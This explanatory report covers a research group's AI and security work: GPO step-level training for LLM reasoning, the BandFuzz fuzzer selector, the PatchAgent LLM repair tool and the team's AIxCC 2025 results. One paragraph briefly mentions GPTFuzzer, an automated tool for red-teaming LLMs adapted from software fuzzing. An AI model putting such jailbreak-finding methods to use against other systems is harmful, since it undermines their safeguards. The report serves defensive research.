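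Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks, trained on text, that can write, answer questions and produce code. When an LLM works through a problem in writing, one bad step can make the answer wrong, but common training methods reward or penalize the answer as a whole. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on new attempts that started from a critical step. Xing and Cheng were coauthors. Wu had moved to Meta and Cheng to Capital One.

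GPO splits a written answer into steps at the line breaks. From the end of each step, the model finishes the answer several times, and GPO records the share of these attempts that are correct. If that share is *Q* and *i* is the number of the step, the value of the step is

$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

The critical step is the one with the largest *A*, meaning the one that most improves the model's chance of success.

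One of the paper's examples is a question about dates. A week ago it was September 1, 2021, and the model has to give the date 24 hours from now. The right answer is September 9. The following four-step answer and its scores are invented, with four attempts from each point:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct attempts from here | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 1 of 4 | |
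| 1 | A week ago it was September 1 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Today is September 8 | 3 of 4 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 24 hours after September 1 is September 2 | 0 of 4 | −0.75 |
| 4 | The answer is September 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

GPO chooses step 2, although the mistake is in step 3. It keeps the first two steps and has the model write the rest again. From there the model often succeeds but sometimes fails, so it can learn from the new attempts. Restarting after step 3 would produce almost only wrong answers.

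The team used these attempts with two training methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, rewards the model for each correct answer. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, and GPO supplies pairs that share their opening steps and differ afterward. The team also combined GPO with three methods related to DPO.

Most of the tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2025, that its makers had trained on the output of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team measured accuracy on seven sets of questions. The four below cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH and AIME) and a range of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro):

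| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.50% | 71.60% | 13.33% | 38.80% |
| PPO | 86.96% | 79.60% | 26.67% | 47.47% |
| PPO with GPO | 87.44% | 87.80% | 30.00% | 51.05% |
| DPO | 86.05% | 82.40% | 20.00% | 48.28% |
| DPO with GPO | 88.48% | 86.80% | 26.67% | 51.93% |

GPO improved the average score in all 35 combinations of training method and question set. Many of the gains were only a point or two. The AIME results are weak evidence because each year's set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.33 points. The 8-point gain on MATH with PPO is much more substantial.

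In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether the choice of step mattered. PPO scored 79.9 percent on MATH when restarted from a random step, almost the same as without restarts, and 87.9 percent when restarted from the steps GPO chose. This is better evidence that choosing critical steps helps than RICE had on its simulated robots, where random restarts did nearly as well. GPO also improved results on MATH for models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

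The team asked 50 college students to pick the most critical step in each of five answers. For each answer, the students chose from four steps, one selected by GPO and three selected at random. Between 44 and 88 percent picked GPO's step, depending on the question, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The random options made the test fairly easy, because some of them may have been obviously unimportant.

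GPO's extra attempts made PPO training take about 1.9 times as long and preparing data for the other methods about 1.8 times as long, so ordinary training with the same amount of computation might close some of the gap. Results generally improved as the number of attempts per step rose from four to about 12. For very long answers, the team grouped several steps into one, which raised accuracy on a set of difficult long problems to 36 percent, 7 points above DPO.

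### Jiahao Yu and other work on language models

Yu earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. While there, he interned at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and worked on attacks against a malware detector. According to his *cv*, Yu began his doctorate under Xing in September 2021. His early papers with the group explained reinforcement learning agents, including those used in security, and by 2023 he was also working on LLMs. That summer he interned at the Chinese company Ant Group, where he worked on automated red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail so that the failures can be fixed.

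Yu created GPTFuzzer (2023) with Xingwei Lin, his adviser at Ant, and others. It is an automated red-teaming tool for LLMs that adapted an idea from software fuzzing, and it later became part of Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit.

Yu, Cheng and Wu also developed EntroPO (2025), a method for training LLMs to work as coding agents. SWE-bench tests such agents on real problems from software projects. According to *Jiahao Yu's Page*, in October 2025 EntroPO ranked first on the benchmark's Lite version and fifth on its Verified version among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models ahead of it on the Verified version were ten times larger.

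Yu was then in the last year of his doctorate and looking for a faculty job. He is now an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, where he leads the Secure Reasoning Lab, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Jiahao Yu*. His research there includes LLM security and using AI to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

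## Using AI to find and repair software flaws: BandFuzz and the AI Cyber Challenge

At Northwestern, Xing's group also built tools that use machine learning to find and repair vulnerabilities. One of them, BandFuzz, won the fuzzing competition at SBFT 2024, a software-testing workshop in Lisbon that April. Several members of the BandFuzz team then worked on a much larger system for the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest.

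### BandFuzz

Every fuzzer relies on assumptions that suit some programs better than others. Running several at once covers more kinds of program but takes more computing power. BandFuzz instead runs one fuzzer at a time on a single processor core, and learns during the test which one to run next. Shi, Li and colleagues introduced it in a two-page paper for the workshop (*BandFuzz*, 2024) and described it in full a year later (*BandFuzz*, 2025). Wenxuan Shi is a doctoral student at Northwestern, and the coauthors include Jiahao Yu, Wenbo Guo and Xing.

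BandFuzz has ten fuzzers to choose from. In each round, which lasts about two minutes, it picks one, gives it the useful inputs that the others have found, runs it and scores the result. The simplest score would be the number of new branches, the points where an input sends the program down a path that no earlier input had taken. But easy branches are plentiful at first, and a single hard one can open up the main part of the program. BandFuzz therefore gives more credit for branches that took longer to find:

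$$r_t=\sum_{b}(t-t_b).$$

The sum covers every new branch *b* found in round *t*, and *t_b* is the round in which any fuzzer first reached the code just before that branch.

In a hypothetical example, one fuzzer finds three new branches in round 50, next to code first reached in round 49, and earns 3 points. In round 51, another fuzzer finds only one branch, but it gets past a check that the fuzzers first reached in round 6, so it earns 45. BandFuzz then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. If the lowest score so far is 0 and the highest is 60, the two fuzzers get 0.05 and 0.75.

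Choosing the next fuzzer is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might turn out to pay better. BandFuzz uses a standard method called Thompson sampling. It treats the rescaled score as the probability that a round counts as a success, and keeps a tally of successes *s* and failures *f* for each fuzzer. Before each round it draws a random number for every fuzzer *k*,

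$$\theta_k\sim\text{Beta}(1+s_k,\,1+f_k),$$

and runs the fuzzer with the highest number. The Beta distribution describes the success rates that are plausible given the tally. If one fuzzer has six successes and two failures and another has one of each, the first will usually get the next turn. The second has such a short record that its true success rate could easily be higher, and it wins the draw about 24 percent of the time. BandFuzz clears the tallies every two hours, because a fuzzer that was good at finding easy branches may be little use once they run out.

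Shi and colleagues tested BandFuzz on 21 programs from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, with ten 24-hour runs on each. Its average score was 95.26, against 94.46 for AFL++, the best of the fuzzers it contains. On FuzzBench, differences under 1 percent count as chance. By that standard, BandFuzz beat AFL++ on five programs, tied on 15 and lost clearly on one, where it scored 77 to AFL++'s 90. Its main advantage is that it rarely does badly. The other eight fuzzers averaged between 59 and 82.

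The SBFT judges also used FuzzBench, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis*. That article says the team had shown that AI alone is not enough for complex security problems. The main experiments only weakly support such a broad conclusion, since they compared fuzzers and ways of choosing among them. But the same belief shaped the group's next system. Researchers are still working on how to choose among fuzzers, and *CAROL* (2026), a paper on this problem, cites both BandFuzz papers.

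### Team 42-b3yond-6ug

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest between cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities in other software without human help. Two US agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Xing and Yan Chen, a professor of computer science at Northwestern, led a competing team called 42-b3yond-6ug. The name refers to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and to the team's aim of going "beyond bug" finding to repair.

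In 2024 DARPA awarded $1 million each to seven small companies to develop their entries. Northwestern Engineering lists one of them as "Team 42-b3yond-6ug, Net Shield LLC". B3YOND, which Xing co-founded according to the notice for Xing's 2026 Chicago talk, has a similar name, but Northwestern's articles about the contest don't mention it.

That August the team was one of seven, out of 42, to advance from the semifinal, which brought another $2 million. Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems* names six doctoral students on the team, including Shi, Yuhang Wu, Zheng Yu and Ziyi Guo. The collaborators from other universities included Yueqi Chen, who had long worked with Xing on the kernel. By the final, about 15 people from five universities were working on the system full time, according to *Two-year Recap*, which a core team member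 wrote under the pen name lkmidas about 12 hours before the final results.

The team was the only one to find a bug in the semifinal's Linux kernel challenge, but its system failed completely on one or two others because of errors in building the target programs, which the team hadn't tested for. After that, lkmidas writes, Xing argued for putting testing and stability first and using methods the team already knew would work, while some members wanted to try newer ideas. The team settled on the principle "Keep It Simple & Stable".

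### BugBuster, from task to patch

In the final, each system received the source code of a real project and the tools to build it. Some tasks covered the whole project and others only a recent change. A system scored points for a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and for a patch that repairs the flaw. The team's system, BugBuster, handled a task in roughly these steps:

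1. A gateway receives the task and stores it in a database. A scheduler finds it there and sends jobs to the other components.
2. Three kinds of fuzzer start work. The largest group handles programs in C. Another runs the contest's standard fuzzer on C and Java, and a third concentrates on recently changed code.
3. Meanwhile, an LLM agent reads the project and writes Python scripts that generate starting inputs for the fuzzers. Another component supplies inputs that triggered past bugs in other projects. If the project is new to the system, a small LLM agent decides which types of file to supply.
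4. When a fuzzer reports a crash, BugBuster runs the input again to confirm it, then groups crashes by their location and type.
5. For each group, an LLM agent tries to write a patch.
6. BugBuster tests each patch against crashes from the other groups. If two patches each stop the other's crashes, it keeps only one, because the contest penalized duplicate patches.
7. A final component submits the proofs and patches, and links those that belong together for bonus points.

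The organizers also sent reports from static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it, and the systems had to judge whether each report was correct. BugBuster checked whether it had already found the reported flaw. If it hadn't, it ran basic checks and then asked an LLM.

LLMs thus had supporting roles, while fuzzers did most of the searching. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final based on the organizers' records and the teams' code, found that BugBuster spent about $1,100 of its $50,000 LLM budget and $38,700 of its $85,000 cloud computing budget.

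### PatchAgent

According to the study, the team used simplified versions of BandFuzz and of PatchAgent, an LLM repair tool from Xing's group. Zheng Yu, Ziyi Guo and colleagues (2025) presented the original repair tool in *PATCHAGENT* at the USENIX Security conference. Their co-authors include Jiahao Yu, Yan Chen, Xing and Dongliang Mu, who had worked on crash analysis with Xing at Penn State.

PatchAgent starts with an input that crashes a program and a report of the crash. The report shows where the program failed, but the mistake may be elsewhere in the code. In one of the paper's examples, a program crashed when it used a bad memory address. A different function, which wasn't in the report's list of calls, had calculated that address without checking a number it was given. A basic LLM agent looked at three lines around the crash, guessed at the cause and added a check in the wrong place.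 A human expert read more of the surrounding code, traced the address back to the other function and put the check there.

PatchAgent gives an LLM two ways to explore the code. It can view a range of lines or look up where a name is defined. The LLM then writes a patch, and PatchAgent compiles the program, runs the crashing input again and runs the project's own tests. If a patch fails, the LLM can read more code and try again. Four further aids make the LLM work more like the expert:

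- PatchAgent rewrites the crash report, removing clutter such as raw memory addresses.
- It does obvious follow-up lookups itself. When the LLM looks up a variable, for example, PatchAgent can also fetch the function that set it.
- It corrects wrong line numbers and widens requests for very short stretches of code.
- It shows the LLM earlier failed patches so that it will try something different.

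The team tested PatchAgent on 178 real vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ programs. It repaired 151 with Claude 3 Opus, the best single model, and 164, or 92 percent, when the results from five models were combined. Running all five cost about $6 per vulnerability. On a sample of 75 cases with GPT-4o, the success rate was 77 percent with all four aids. The automatic corrections made the biggest difference. Without them, the LLM often got the format of a patch wrong, and the success rate fell to 39 percent. PatchAgent also repaired eight of ten vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training cutoff, so memorized fixes can't explain all of its success.

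In these results, a flaw counts as "repaired" if its patch passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues later had two reviewers check patches that two other LLM agents had written for flaws from the AIxCC final. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38 percent from one agent and 46 percent from the other were still wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw in place, and others changed what the program did. Those rates don't apply directly to PatchAgent, which was tested on different flaws, but its true share of correct repairs is probably below 92 percent.

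Zheng Yu and colleagues say that some of them and members of 42-b3yond-6ug re-engineered PatchAgent for AIxCC and used part of its capabilities. The contest version tried 16 combinations of settings and background information. It left out the projects' own tests, although those tests had caught about 6 percent of the bad patches in the PatchAgent experiments.

### The 2025 final

The seven systems worked on 53 challenges for about 143 hours without human intervention. A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on a static-analysis report up to 1. All three lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline. A system earned a bonus for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw and lost points for wrong links.

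| Team | Proofs of vulnerability | Patches | Static-analysis reports | Linked findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
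| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The scores come from Zhang and colleagues. One of them, Taesoo Kim, was on the winning team, but the group took the results from the organizers' database.

BugBuster ranked second at finding vulnerabilities and first at judging static-analysis reports, with 10 of 13 verdicts correct. It came sixth overall because of its low patch score. The study, citing an open letter from the team, attributes that score to a bug in the team's patch submission system.

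Without the bug, the team might have finished fourth or fifth, by a rough calculation. With Shellphish's patch score instead of its own, it would have had 105.0 − 14.2 + 54.3 = 145.1 points and finished fifth. More working patches would also have meant more linked findings. With Shellphish's score for those too, the total would have been 159.4, enough for fourth. BugBuster had found more vulnerabilities than Shellphish, so it might have scored even higher, but third place was another 51 points away.

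### Stability and new ideas

The final largely supports Xing's view that stability should come first. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Accuracy also mattered, since Theori would have placed second without its penalties for wrong submissions. In laboratory tests, a standard fuzzer running on many processors found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organizers had prepared. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

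BugBuster did keep running during the last phase. Only eight of the 13 static-analysis reports came before that phase, so at least two of its ten correct verdicts must have come during it. The failure was in a part of the system that the team had little time to test. The organizers settled the rules on duplicates and accuracy penalties late in the contest, and shortly before the deadline the team wrote new components to choose and submit patches. Before the results were known, lkmidas called this "a nightmare for testing". The principle was sound, but the team couldn't apply it to the component that lost the most points.

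The case for more ambitious use of LLMs is also strong. lkmidas writes that the team had not expected a design built mainly around LLMs to be effective, and that "we were proven very wrong on this". lkmidas based that judgment on interviews with other teams, before any scores were out, and the Java results support it. The ordinary fuzzer found 30 of the 40 prepared vulnerabilities in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, the two teams lkmidas describes as putting LLMs first, had the highest scores for finding Java vulnerabilities, 31.6 and 29.7, compared with BugBuster's 21.1. On C, BugBuster scored 49.1, well ahead of both.

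The team used so little of its LLM budget that it could have added an LLM search for Java flaws while keeping its fuzzers. Team Atlanta combined the two approaches and won, though it also spent the most on both LLMs and computing.

AI has since taken on more of this work. In April 2026, Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the nonprofit OWASP, said that systems like Anthropic's Mythos were speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities (Fortune, 2026). *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system that CERT Polska is building to do the preparation for fuzzing that used to take people many hours.

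### Xing's public statements on AI

In Northwestern's articles, Xing talks about the value of AI for defense. After the SBFT win, Xing called BandFuzz "tangible evidence that AI can facilitate automatic bug hunting and fixing" and said it promised to strengthen digital security for the general public. The claim about bug hunting is well supported, but BandFuzz only finds bugs. The evidence on fixing comes from PatchAgent and AIxCC.

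After the semifinal, Xing called fully using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities "a ground-breaking endeavor" and said that "maximizing the usage of AI techniques" could greatly improve security systems. But the approach Xing later recommended to the team relied mostly on established methods and left nearly 98 percent of the team's LLM budget unspent.
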